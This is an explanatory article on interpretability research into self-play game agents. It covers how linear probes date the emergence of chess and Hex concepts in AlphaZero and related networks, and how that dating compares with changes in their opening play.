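# When concepts emerge during the training of self-play game agents, and whether behaviour follows

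## How does an agent teach itself a game, and how can a concept be looked for inside it?

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against current or past copies of itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, with only the rules of each game, and reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours.

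Chess teachers usually begin with material, the rough worth of the pieces each side has left. Conventionally, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or a bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero's neural network starts with random weights, so its evaluation of a position has nothing to do with material at first, but comes to depend on it during training. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, estimated how much each kind of piece counted in the network's evaluations, and found that the values settled close to the conventional ones. The program's play improved enormously over the same training run. This raises the question of whether the network first came to represent material and then chose better moves because of it, or whether the good moves came first.

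Win rates alone can't show whether an agent has learned a concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), a study of how AlphaZero learns the board game Hex, argues that strong results can mask flaws and don't show whether a system is right for the right reasons. Researchers therefore look for traces of a concept inside the network, examine the agent's behaviour separately, and repeat both measurements at many points in training.

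### The rules of chess, Go and Hex

In chess, two players start with sixteen pieces each on a board of 64 squares and capture enemy pieces, normally by moving onto their squares. A king under attack is in check. If no legal move can end the attack, it is checkmate and the attacker wins. Games can also end in a draw, and often do among strong players.

Go players put stones on the points of a grid. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and a connected group of stones that loses its last liberty comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

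Hex is played on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each of the two players owns a pair of opposite edges. They take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell, and the first to link their two edges with an unbroken chain of their stones wins. Stones are never moved or captured. Draws are impossible because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player. With perfect play, the first player, black, wins.

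The simplest useful shape in Hex is the bridge, which is two stones of one colour that do not touch but have two empty cells next to both of them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner of the bridge can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

Jones (2021) trained the Hex agents in this literature for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, about 200 of them, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Human players usually offset black's advantage with a swap rule, which lets the second player switch sides after the opening move. Jones left the rule out to keep the program simple and instead had each pair of agents play matches with both colours. Jones stopped at 9×9 because an older program, MoHex, can play perfectly up to that size, which provided a fixed standard to measure the agents against.

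### The training loop

The core of AlphaZero is one neural network with two outputs. For a position s it computes

(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a single number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. The probabilities in p, before any search, are the raw policy. The part of the network that produces v is the value head. With random weights neither output is of any use: the raw policy spreads its probability more or less evenly over the opening moves, however bad they are.

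AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, rather than simply playing the move to which the raw policy gives the highest probability. Each simulation in the search starts at the current position and follows a line of moves and replies. It favours moves that the raw policy rates highly and that did well in earlier simulations, with some allowance for moves that those simulations neglected. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the value head evaluates it, and the search uses this value to update its estimate of every move along the line. The more simulations try a move from the current position, the more likely the agent is to play it. The chess agent of McGrath and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move during training.

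Search can overturn the raw policy's first choice. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes training such a system with little computing power, gives two typical cases: a promising move turns out to allow a strong reply, or an unremarkable move turns out to lead to a better position.

When a game ends, its positions go into a buffer. Each position has two labels: the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, and the final result of the game. In the chess study, the buffer held the latest million positions. Each training step draws a batch of 4,096 positions from the buffer and adjusts the weights to bring the raw policy closer to the search's shares and v closer to the actual result. The updated network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

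An agent can improve by learning only from its own games because the network plays better with search than without it, so the games contain better moves than the raw policy would have made. Jones calls this process amplification. Plaat (2026), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, adds that the agent begins as a beginner playing a beginner, and the problems get harder only as it improves. Plaat also distinguishes between search during training, which generates examples for the network to learn from, and search afterwards, which picks the moves in real games. The raw policy is therefore always learning to imitate moves that search chose with the help of an earlier network.

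Programs differ in how far the version that plays the training games lags behind the version being trained. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, the best version so far played the training games, and a newer version replaced it only after winning a match by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped the match and continually updates a single network. In the chess study, the network that played the games was updated to match the network in training every 1,000 steps.

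DeepMind saved a checkpoint at the same moments, a copy of the network as it stood at that point in training. Researchers need checkpoints to work out the order in which things emerged, because they can show the same positions to different copies and compare the results. They can't recover what happened between two neighbouring copies, so the spacing limits how precisely they can date a change. The chess run lasted a million steps. Jones saved 21 copies in a run that used its full budget, on a schedule exponential in computing effort, so the later copies are much further apart than the early ones.

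### Concepts and probes

"Concept" is a vague word, and the chess study makes it precise in the simplest possible way. A concept is a function c that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, which chess players regard as a small advantage,

c(position) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns, or values on a continuous scale, such as the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, gives to the position. In Hex, the function can return 1 if the board contains a bridge and 0 if it doesn't. People defined all of these concepts in advance. The definitions don't specify what a player should do with a bishop pair or a bridge, which is one reason behaviour needs a separate test.

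To find out whether the network carries the concept, researchers use its activations, the numbers that each layer computes when the network processes a position. AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 of them after each of its 20 main blocks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a very simple model to such numbers, a linear probe:

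prediction = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·z is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b is added to that sum. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher computes c for many thousands of positions, chooses w and b so that the predictions match as closely as possible, and tests the probe on positions that were not used to fit it. None of this changes the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, which take a reading without affecting what they measure. Fitting a separate probe for each layer at each checkpoint shows when and where the concept became easy to extract.

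A high probe reading on its own proves little, because some concepts can be read directly from the input. For example, a probe can count the pieces when given the raw board instead of the network's activations. Everything the network computes comes from the board, so strictly speaking it adds no information about a position. It can only put the information into a form that a simple model can use.

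A probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on images of handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. In chess, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites probes that scored 0.89 for castling rights (whether a side may still make a special joint move of king and rook) on a randomly initialised model that reads games as text. Castling rights correlate with the move number and with how the text of a game looks, so a probe can guess them without any representation of the board.

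Another danger is that the probe does the learning itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in language models, using probes trained to predict each word's part of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a more flexible probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the flexible probe was much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. Selectivity remains a standard check,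 and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it the same way.

The game studies adapted these ideas in different ways. Lovering and colleagues shuffled the cells of every Hex board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the shapes, and subtracted the accuracy of a probe on the shuffled boards. McGrath and colleagues compared their chess probes with probes on the raw input and with probes for random numbers. In this literature, a concept is readable when a probe predicts it from the activations better than a stated control does. The standard is not equally strict in both games, and there's no agreed accuracy at which a concept counts as present.

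Even with the best control, a probe can give wrong results in two ways. It may detect something that only correlates with the concept, a possibility McGrath and colleagues concede for their own results. Or the network may represent the concept in a form too scattered or too nonlinear for the probe to detect, so the concept will seem to emerge late or never.

### What counts as behaviour

An agent's "behaviour" can mean the move its raw policy prefers, the move it chooses after search, or the results of whole games. These three measurements can differ. Suppose that capturing a knight in a chess game loses the queen three moves later. The raw policy may put most of its probability on the capture, while the same network with 800 simulations of search may find the refutation and play another move. The agent may still lose the game because of a blunder twenty moves later.

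An agent can be much stronger with search than with its raw policy alone. Papers usually report strength as Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. According to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), search made AlphaGo Zero about 2,000 points stronger than its raw policy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a network of the Go program KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search. With 512 simulations per move, the same network's estimated rating rose by about 1,760 points, far above the best human. In chess, a bot that used only the raw policy of Leela, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, had ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024)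 places that well above most amateurs and clearly below the best humans, whereas Leela with search competes to be the strongest engine in the world.

Intermediate settings are also possible. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested AlphaZero with the raw policy alone, with 400 simulations of search, and with the value head alone, playing the legal move that led to the position it rated best. Jones varied the amount of search given to individual checkpoints in Hex and found that more search could make the same checkpoint much stronger. A checkpoint's playing strength is therefore defined only for a given amount of search.

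Game results also combine the effects of everything an agent has learned, so a rise in Elo could come from a better grasp of material or from many other improvements. To tie play to one concept, Lovering and colleagues built behavioural tests from positions in which the agent does well only if it acts on that concept. They gave these tests to both the raw policy and the agent with search. McGrath and colleagues tracked the raw policy's preferences in well-known openings, and also had checkpoints play each other so that a grandmaster could compare their styles. Some video-game agents don't use search, so the raw policy's choice is the action they take.

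### Which could come first

Comparing when a concept emerges with when play changes requires an onset for each measure, defined as the first checkpoint at which the measure rises above its starting level by a stated amount. These onsets can occur in any order.

The concept may emerge before the behaviour. For example, the network might first represent bridges because doing so helps the value head predict who will win, and only later choose moves that reflect the concept. Lovering and colleagues describe this as a real possibility. This order would fit the natural idea that an agent must grasp a concept before it can use it, but would not prove it, since one thing can precede another without causing it.

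An agent's play may reflect a concept before a probe can find that concept in its network. If the agent uses search, the search can find moves that work, and the network can be trained on them long before it represents any general reason why they work. If the raw policy, which plays without search, improves first, search during play can't be the explanation. The network may be relying on a narrower cue that is enough in the test positions, or it may have the concept but the probe can't detect it.

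The two may also appear to rise together, because one depends closely on the other, because both depend on something else the network has just learned, or because the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

Whether a concept or the matching behaviour seems to emerge first depends a good deal on the choice of threshold. A five-point rise in probe accuracy doesn't represent the same amount of learning as a five-point rise in test success, and a measure that rises early but slowly can reach the threshold before one that rises late but steeply. The order can also differ within one agent, with a concept becoming readable after the moves chosen with search have improved but before the raw policy has. Two studies that disagree about whether concepts or play come first may therefore have measured different things.

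## When do human chess concepts become readable in AlphaZero's network?

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's 20-block chess network for well over a hundred human concepts, at many checkpoints over its million training steps. Many were barely readable for about the first 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the run, and then their probe scores rose steeply. A few faded again later, and some never became readable. The study came out as a preprint in 2021 and in *PNAS* in 2022.

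### The concepts and the positions

Many of the concepts come from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine with a handwritten evaluation function. The function adds up separate terms for material, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, space, threats against enemy pieces, and imbalance, which adjusts for how a piece's value depends on the other pieces on the board. Each term, like the total, is a number that a probe can be trained to predict. McGrath and colleagues chose this older version so they could relate their results to *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's chess by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

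They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, most of them simpler. These include whether the player to move is in check, whether that player can capture the enemy queen, whether the opponent threatens mate in one, and whether a pawn is pinned to its king, meaning that moving it could expose the king to attack.

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games drawn at random from ChessBase, a large commercial database, and removed duplicate positions. For each concept with a numerical value, they trained the probe on 100,000 positions, tuned it on another 30,000 and tested it on a further 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left less data for rare concepts (the smallest training set had 50,363 positions). Without this balancing, a probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one could output "no" every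 time and nearly always be right.

### How the probes are fitted and scored

With 16,384 weights and only 100,000 positions, a probe could easily fit accidents of the sample. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

The second part is a penalty on the total size of the weights. It pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the activations and is called sparse. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried several values of λ and kept the one whose probe predicted best on positions outside the training set.

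For numerical concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination, r²:

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average, added up)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0. Suppose the pawn difference in four test positions is −1, 0, 0 and 1, and a probe predicts −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Guessing the average, 0, every time gives squared errors that add up to 2. The probe's squared errors add up to 0.5, so r² = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Even with an r² of 0.75, the probe's errors are about half as large as those from guessing the average.

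For yes-or-no concepts, the score is

2 × (share of correct answers) − 1

Tossing a coin scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gets 75% right scores 0.5.

McGrath and colleagues point out that the r² of the best possible linear function is proportional to the information about the concept that a linear function can get from the activations, a quantity known as predictive V-information. A rise in r² during training then means that a linear function can get more information about the concept from the network's activations.

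### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint. They plotted the results for each concept (what) as a surface, which they call a what-when-where plot. One horizontal axis shows the training step (when), the other shows the network block from 0 to 20 (where), and the height shows the probe's score.

The surface shows when in training the concept became readable to a probe at a given block, such as block 10. It also shows, for any single checkpoint, how deep in the network the concept becomes readable.

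Block 0 (the raw input) and step 0 (the untrained network) form two edges of the surface and serve as controls. A probe's score is evidence of learning only where it exceeds the scores at both edges. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random labels, and these scored zero at every block and training step.

### What the plots show for AlphaZero

In many of the plots, the score stays low across the whole network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it climbs quickly over the first blocks and usually levels off around block 10, halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network does the computation relevant to these concepts in its early blocks, and that the later blocks either choose moves or compute things their list of concepts doesn't cover. They also used non-negative matrix factorisation to break the activations down into recurring patterns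 without human labels. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained, which fits the idea that the human concepts mainly describe the first half of the network.

The total Stockfish score became readable a little earlier than most concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that probes began to detect it after 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, the probes' r² had passed 0.75 in the blocks beyond the tenth, and it levelled off near 128,000 steps. The score did not become much more readable over the next 870,000 steps.

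Some of the gap between this plateau and a perfect r² of 1 may come from positions that the network assesses better than the Stockfish score the probe was meant to match, rather than from something the network failed to learn. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.05% of the probe's errors at block 10 of the final network, where the probe did best. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces currently on the board, including a queen that is about to be captured. This does little harm, because Stockfish searches deeper when an exchange is under way. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so the network itself has to allow for the recapture.

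The score for mate threats keeps rising through the network instead of levelling off at the halfway point. Detecting whether the opponent threatens mate in one requires considering moves not yet played, so McGrath and colleagues interpret the continued rise as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead.

Other concepts become readable and then less so, either deeper in the network or later in training. Probes can read Stockfish's imbalance term from the early blocks but not from the last one. The threats term is also most readable early in the network. During training, the match between the network and Stockfish's threats formula improves at first and then gets worse as AlphaZero becomes stronger. After about 100,000 steps, even Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from the later blocks.

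The structure of the network makes this fading more interesting than it might seem. Each block adds its own output to what it received:

z(next block) = z(this block) + f(z(this block))

A concept readable at block 5 will therefore still be readable at block 15 unless the blocks in between overwrite it or mix it with other things. The fading plausibly occurs because AlphaZero's later blocks combine the ingredients differently from the formula, which people wrote for a different program, and the difference grows as AlphaZero gets stronger. It doesn't mean that AlphaZero stopped representing threats, since mate threats remained readable to the end.

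Some pawn concepts never became readable. This is the least informative result in the study, because the plots would look the same whether the network doesn't use these concepts or represents them in a form that a sparse linear probe can't find.

### Do the results hold up in other agents?

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero a second time from different random weights and repeated the probes. They published a full set of plots for the second run, but no measure of how closely the two runs agree. Readers can compare the plots by eye, but they can't put a margin of error on a point in training such as 32,000 steps. The step counts the study names also tend to double from one to the next (16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000), so they are best read as rough stages.

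DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on it. They can use Leela Chess Zero, an open program that also learns by self-play and whose developers publish checkpoints. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, took 12 checkpoints from a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's 20-block architecture. They chose more checkpoints from early in training, where they expected the most change. At each block they probed for eight yes-or-no concepts, including check, material advantage, threats to either queen and doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file), with a set of random labels as a control.

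The plots looked very similar to AlphaZero's. Check was the first concept to become strongly readable, and threats to the two queens followed soon after. The pawn concepts were easier to read in the earlier layers. This is good evidence that the general pattern isn't specific to DeepMind's program or to one training run.

The replication doesn't confirm the timing, though. The number of games between Leela versions varies, which Hammersborg and Strümke say rules out any direct mapping between their checkpoints and AlphaZero's training steps. All eight of their concepts were also yes-or-no. They didn't test Stockfish's total score, imbalance or threats, so the replication doesn't show whether the numerical terms that faded in AlphaZero also fade in Leela.

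The same two researchers, Hammersborg and Strümke, had earlier trained their own chess agents on boards small enough for a university budget. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) describes one agent trained on a 4×5 board for 100 rounds of 250 games and another trained on a 6×6 board for 400 rounds of 500 games. The researchers probed both agents for four concepts: material advantage, a threat to the opponent's queen, a mate threat, and check.

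In the 4×5 agent, material advantage became readable first, followed by the threat to the queen at around 30 rounds and the mate threat at around 50. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this order to the agent's early play, which is more or less random and leads to checkmate only by accident. A side with more pieces controls more squares and delivers accidental checkmate more often, so material is a simple and reliable clue to the winner. The queen controls more squares than any other piece, so a threat to it is the next best clue.

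Check never became more than weakly readable in the 4×5 agent, although the agent learned to play very well. Hammersborg and Strümke had searched the whole 4×5 game and found that perfect play leads to a draw, and the trained agent drew almost all of its games against itself. They had expected check to matter because it restricts which moves are legal. They tentatively attribute the weak result to a different balance of legal and illegal moves on such a small board. In the 6×6 agent, check did become readable and kept developing throughout training.

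Probes could detect material advantage and mate threats in the 6×6 agent before it had played any games, which is why the untrained network is needed as a control. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this early detection to the network's larger size and its skip connections, which carry each block's input forward unchanged. The 4×5 network had no skip connections.

Chess concepts don't seem to emerge in a fixed order across these agents. Check comes first in Leela but hardly appears on the 4×5 board. Simple concepts that help predict the winner or limit the available moves often become readable early, though this depends a good deal on the board and the network.

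### How far to trust the dates

There is no agreed r² at which a concept counts as present, so the date for the total Stockfish score depends on the standard. It could be soon after 16,000 training steps if any clear rise counts, 64,000 if r² must reach 0.75, or 128,000 if r² must have stopped rising. Statistical significance doesn't settle the question. With 30,000 test positions, chance moves the score for a yes-or-no concept by only about 0.01, so a rise from 0 to 0.05 would almost certainly be real, but the probe would still be wrong nearly half the time.

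Comparing two concepts is harder still. A score of 0.5 means 75% correct answers for check, but for mobility it means that the probe's squared error is half that of guessing the average. So check reaching 0.5 before mobility doesn't show that the network learned check first. It is safest to compare checkpoints for one concept at a time.

Sparse probes can also miss information that the network spreads across many activations. If one activation carries a concept at full strength, the probe can read it with a single weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum in the penalty. If 100 activations each carry the same signal at a tenth of the strength, the probe needs 100 weights of 0.1, which add 10. The larger penalty may lead the fitting procedure to choose weights that predict the concept less well. McGrath and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning λ for each probe. Hammersborg and Strümke used one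 fixed value throughout their small-board study, so there is more reason to doubt their weak result for check on the 4×5 board.

A linear probe cannot detect some concepts, whatever its weights. In an endgame where each side has one bishop, a network might have one activation for "my bishop is on light squares" and another for "my opponent's bishop is on light squares". The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of the two activations can separate those cases from the rest, so a linear probe would fail even though the activations contain the information. Hammersborg and Strümke argue, following Alain and Bengio, that deep networks tend to end up with simple, linear representations. That may well be true near the output, but the argument gives less reason to expect such representations in the middle of the network or at a checkpoint from early in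 training. A late onset may therefore show only when a concept became readable by a linear probe, which could be later than when the network first represented it.

Probing with positions from human games may also date concepts too late. At 5,000 steps, AlphaZero has trained on games between near-beginners, and positions from experienced players' games are unlike those it has seen. It may handle material competently in the messy positions from its training but fail on the ones in ChessBase. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, warn more generally that different sets of probe positions can give inconsistent results.

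Human games do have the advantage of testing every checkpoint on the same positions, so any change in the score must come from the network. If each checkpoint were tested on positions from its own games, the test would change along with the agent. Hammersborg and Strümke compromised on small boards, where no human database exists, by having all their checkpoints play each other with some randomness in the moves. They drew 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples per concept from these games. Concepts still emerged over training in these agents, so the emergence itself can't be an effect of using human games. It is unknown whether the 32,000 figure for AlphaZero would hold with a different set of positions.

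The most serious doubt is that a probe may detect only something correlated with the concept. The side with more material usually wins, so once AlphaZero is good at predicting the result, a probe for material can do fairly well by reading that prediction. The controls don't exclude this, because neither the raw board nor an untrained network contains a good prediction of the result. McGrath and colleagues also tested their probes on positions from the same database they used to fit them, so a probe that relied on a correlate found throughout human chess would pass the test. Some of the many concepts that rise near 32,000 steps may even do so together because their probes are all picking up one improvement in the network's prediction of the result.

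Testing a probe on a different kind of position can reveal whether it relies on a correlate of the concept. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues did this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), using Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on each side's back row at the start of the game. They probed a single finished network, the transformer from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than by self-play. Their results therefore help show what probes measure, but not when concepts emerge. They fitted probes for six strategic concepts on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960. The accuracy of a logistic probe fell from 79.6% to 67.9% for knight outposts (advanced squares from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away), but only from 70.6% to 69.2% for control of the centre.

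Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. They describe the losses as 10–20%, but most of the drops in their results are under 10 percentage points, and they had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. The drops may also come from the probes. A probe fitted on ordinary chess can learn features that tend to accompany an outpost in ordinary openings, then fail when those features are missing, even if the network represents outposts well. Either way, a high score on familiar positions is weaker evidence of a concept than it appears, and AlphaZero's probes may have the same problem.

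Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept doesn't show what the network does with it. Both of the small-board agents came to represent material advantage, which people use to judge who will win, but Hammersborg and Strümke caution that they can't guarantee their agents made the same connection.

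## Do AlphaZero's opening moves and style change when the concepts appear?

AlphaZero's opening moves change sharply at about the time many concepts become readable. For the first 25,000 training steps, the raw policy spreads its probability almost evenly across opening moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it shifts towards the moves strong human players choose. By then, material already influences the network's evaluations, while king safety, threats and mobility are only starting to have much influence. These figures come from the behavioural half of the study by McGrath and colleagues, which also includes a former world champion's comparison of games from different stages of training.

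### How much each concept counts in the evaluation

To see how the concepts relate to the network's outputs, McGrath and colleagues fitted another kind of model that ignores the activations. It takes the values of several concepts in a position and predicts v, the value head's estimate of the result:

predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the concept values, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of v. McGrath and colleagues fitted new weights for every checkpoint, using 100,000 positions each time. A large weight means the network's evaluations at that checkpoint vary strongly with the concept.

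They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, an extra pawn would give a predicted v of about 0.20 and an extra queen about 0.95. The queen would then be worth 1.8/0.2 = 9 pawns. The piece values found this way came close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats. They put all six on a common scale to make their weights comparable. In the 2021 preprint, they report that material begins to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000.

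The 2022 version in *PNAS* gives earlier dates than the preprint. In it, McGrath and colleagues report that the weights for material and space differ significantly from zero at 2,000 steps, while those for king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially only from 32,000. The date for material therefore depends on whether it marks the first detectable influence or a sizeable one. The date for space changes even more, since the preprint describes space as a minor concept that emerges late. Material comes before king safety, threats and mobility in both versions, so that order is more trustworthy than any single date.

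Doggers writes in the Chess.com report *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that the weight of material levels off and then falls as mobility and king safety become more important. Imbalance gets a small weight at around 32,000 steps, which soon drops to almost nothing. Probes also can't read imbalance from the network's last block, so both methods indicate that it plays little direct part in the evaluation.

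These weights are still only correlations. Stockfish's terms overlap, since a player who faces many threats often has an unsafe king as well, and the fitting procedure divides the credit between them. The value head also only evaluates positions, so McGrath and colleagues examined the raw policy to find out which moves the network favours.

### When the standard openings appear

Chess players write a move as its number and the square the piece moves to, with a letter for any piece other than a pawn (N for a knight, B for a bishop). White's two most popular first moves are 1.e4 and 1.d4, which advance the pawn in front of the king or the queen by two squares. Three dots mark a move by Black, as in 1...e5.

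White has 20 legal first moves, and for about 25,000 steps the raw policy gives them all roughly the same probability. Then the probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 rise quickly. McGrath and colleagues found that the network fully adopted 1.e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

Black's replies to 1.e4 follow the same pattern. Black also has 20 legal moves, and human players mostly choose one of four: 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 or 1...e6. An untrained network gives these four a combined probability of about 20%, as it would any four moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their share rises to 80%.

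Some of the moves the network adopts in this period don't last. After 1.e4 e5, the raw policy starts to favour both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3. The preference for 2.d4 fades almost as quickly as it appeared, and 2.Nf3, the usual human choice, becomes standard. A recognisable opening move can therefore become more probable for a time before the network settles on a better one.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has to learn the value of material before it can learn which openings are good. Near-beginners give pieces away so often that the choice between 1.e4 and 1.f3, a poor move that weakens the king's defences, hardly affects the result. The network therefore has little reason to prefer either. Once both sides can hold on to their pieces, the small advantage from a good opening affects the result more. This explanation is sensible, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

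All of these opening preferences come from the raw policy, without search, and the same checkpoints might have chosen other moves after 800 simulations. Silver and colleagues had earlier tracked openings in AlphaZero's training games, where search does help choose the moves. AlphaZero discovered all 12 openings that each occurred more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games, and played them frequently during training. But Silver and colleagues used an earlier training run and fitted no probes, so we can't tell from their counts whether the openings entered the games before or after the concepts became readable.

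### AlphaZero narrowed its choices while people widened theirs

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. In bits, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one move. If all 20 first moves have a probability of 1/20, the sum comes to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If one move has all the probability, the entropy is 0.

The entropy of AlphaZero's raw policy for the first move started at 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, it had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three training runs that McGrath and colleagues compared. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^H equally likely moves, so the effective number of first moves fell from 20 to about seven or eight.

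Human chess moved in the opposite direction, towards more varied first moves. In the 135 games recorded between 1400 and 1800, White's favourite first move was 1.e4, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits, about the same as playing one move 94% of the time and a single alternative the other 6%. Players later took up 1.d4 and more flexible moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy in top-level games had risen to 1.87 bits, which is between the values for three and four equally likely moves.

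The contrast is partly because the earliest surviving human games come from people who already knew how to play, while AlphaZero's record includes its time as a complete beginner. The human figures also combine the choices of many players, and AlphaZero is only one player. Some of the spread across AlphaZero's first moves that remains at the end of training comes from randomness that DeepMind added to the training games to make them more varied. The raw policy learns from those games, so it keeps some probability on every first move. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into a late swing towards 1.d4.

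Entropy also doesn't measure how good the preferred moves are. A raw policy that always played 1.f3, a weak first move, would have an entropy of 0. The shift in AlphaZero's probability towards 1.e4, 1.d4 and the standard replies is better evidence that it learned something about openings.

### The same concepts can lead to different openings

The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings in chess, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black has two main replies, which many experts now consider equally good. The more traditional is 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn. The other, 3...Nf6, is the Berlin defence. Experts long thought it slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov, as Doggers recounts.

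McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights and compared the raw policy's probabilities for these replies after a million steps:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly prefer the Berlin and the other two strongly prefer 3...a6, although one might expect each network to split its probability between the replies if they are about equally good. Self-play probably reinforces early preferences. Search spends more simulations on moves that the raw policy favours, so those moves appear in more training games and the network trains more on the positions that follow. A small accidental lead early on could grow into a strong preference.

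The habit of playing the Berlin also forms later than the basic opening preferences. In the run that McGrath and colleagues plotted in detail, the Berlin became dominant after around 100,000 steps. The training schedule also cut the learning rate, which sets how much each step adjusts the weights, to a tenth of its previous value at 100,000 steps. This cut may partly explain the timing.

The development of concepts seems to have varied much less. McGrath and colleagues probed two runs, numbered 3 and 1, and call it remarkably consistent across them. If those numbers follow the order of the table, the two networks had very similar concept plots but opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez. Nenad Tomašev, one of the researchers, told Doggers that he had wondered whether chess theory has a natural order of development. Nobody can rerun human history, but he said retraining AlphaZero offered a way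 to test this. He found some stability between runs, but said it was by no means absolute.

Material, mobility and king safety may be enough to rule out a bad reply to the Ruy Lopez but not to choose between two good ones. A network's preference for 3...a6 therefore can't show whether it has learned a given concept.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

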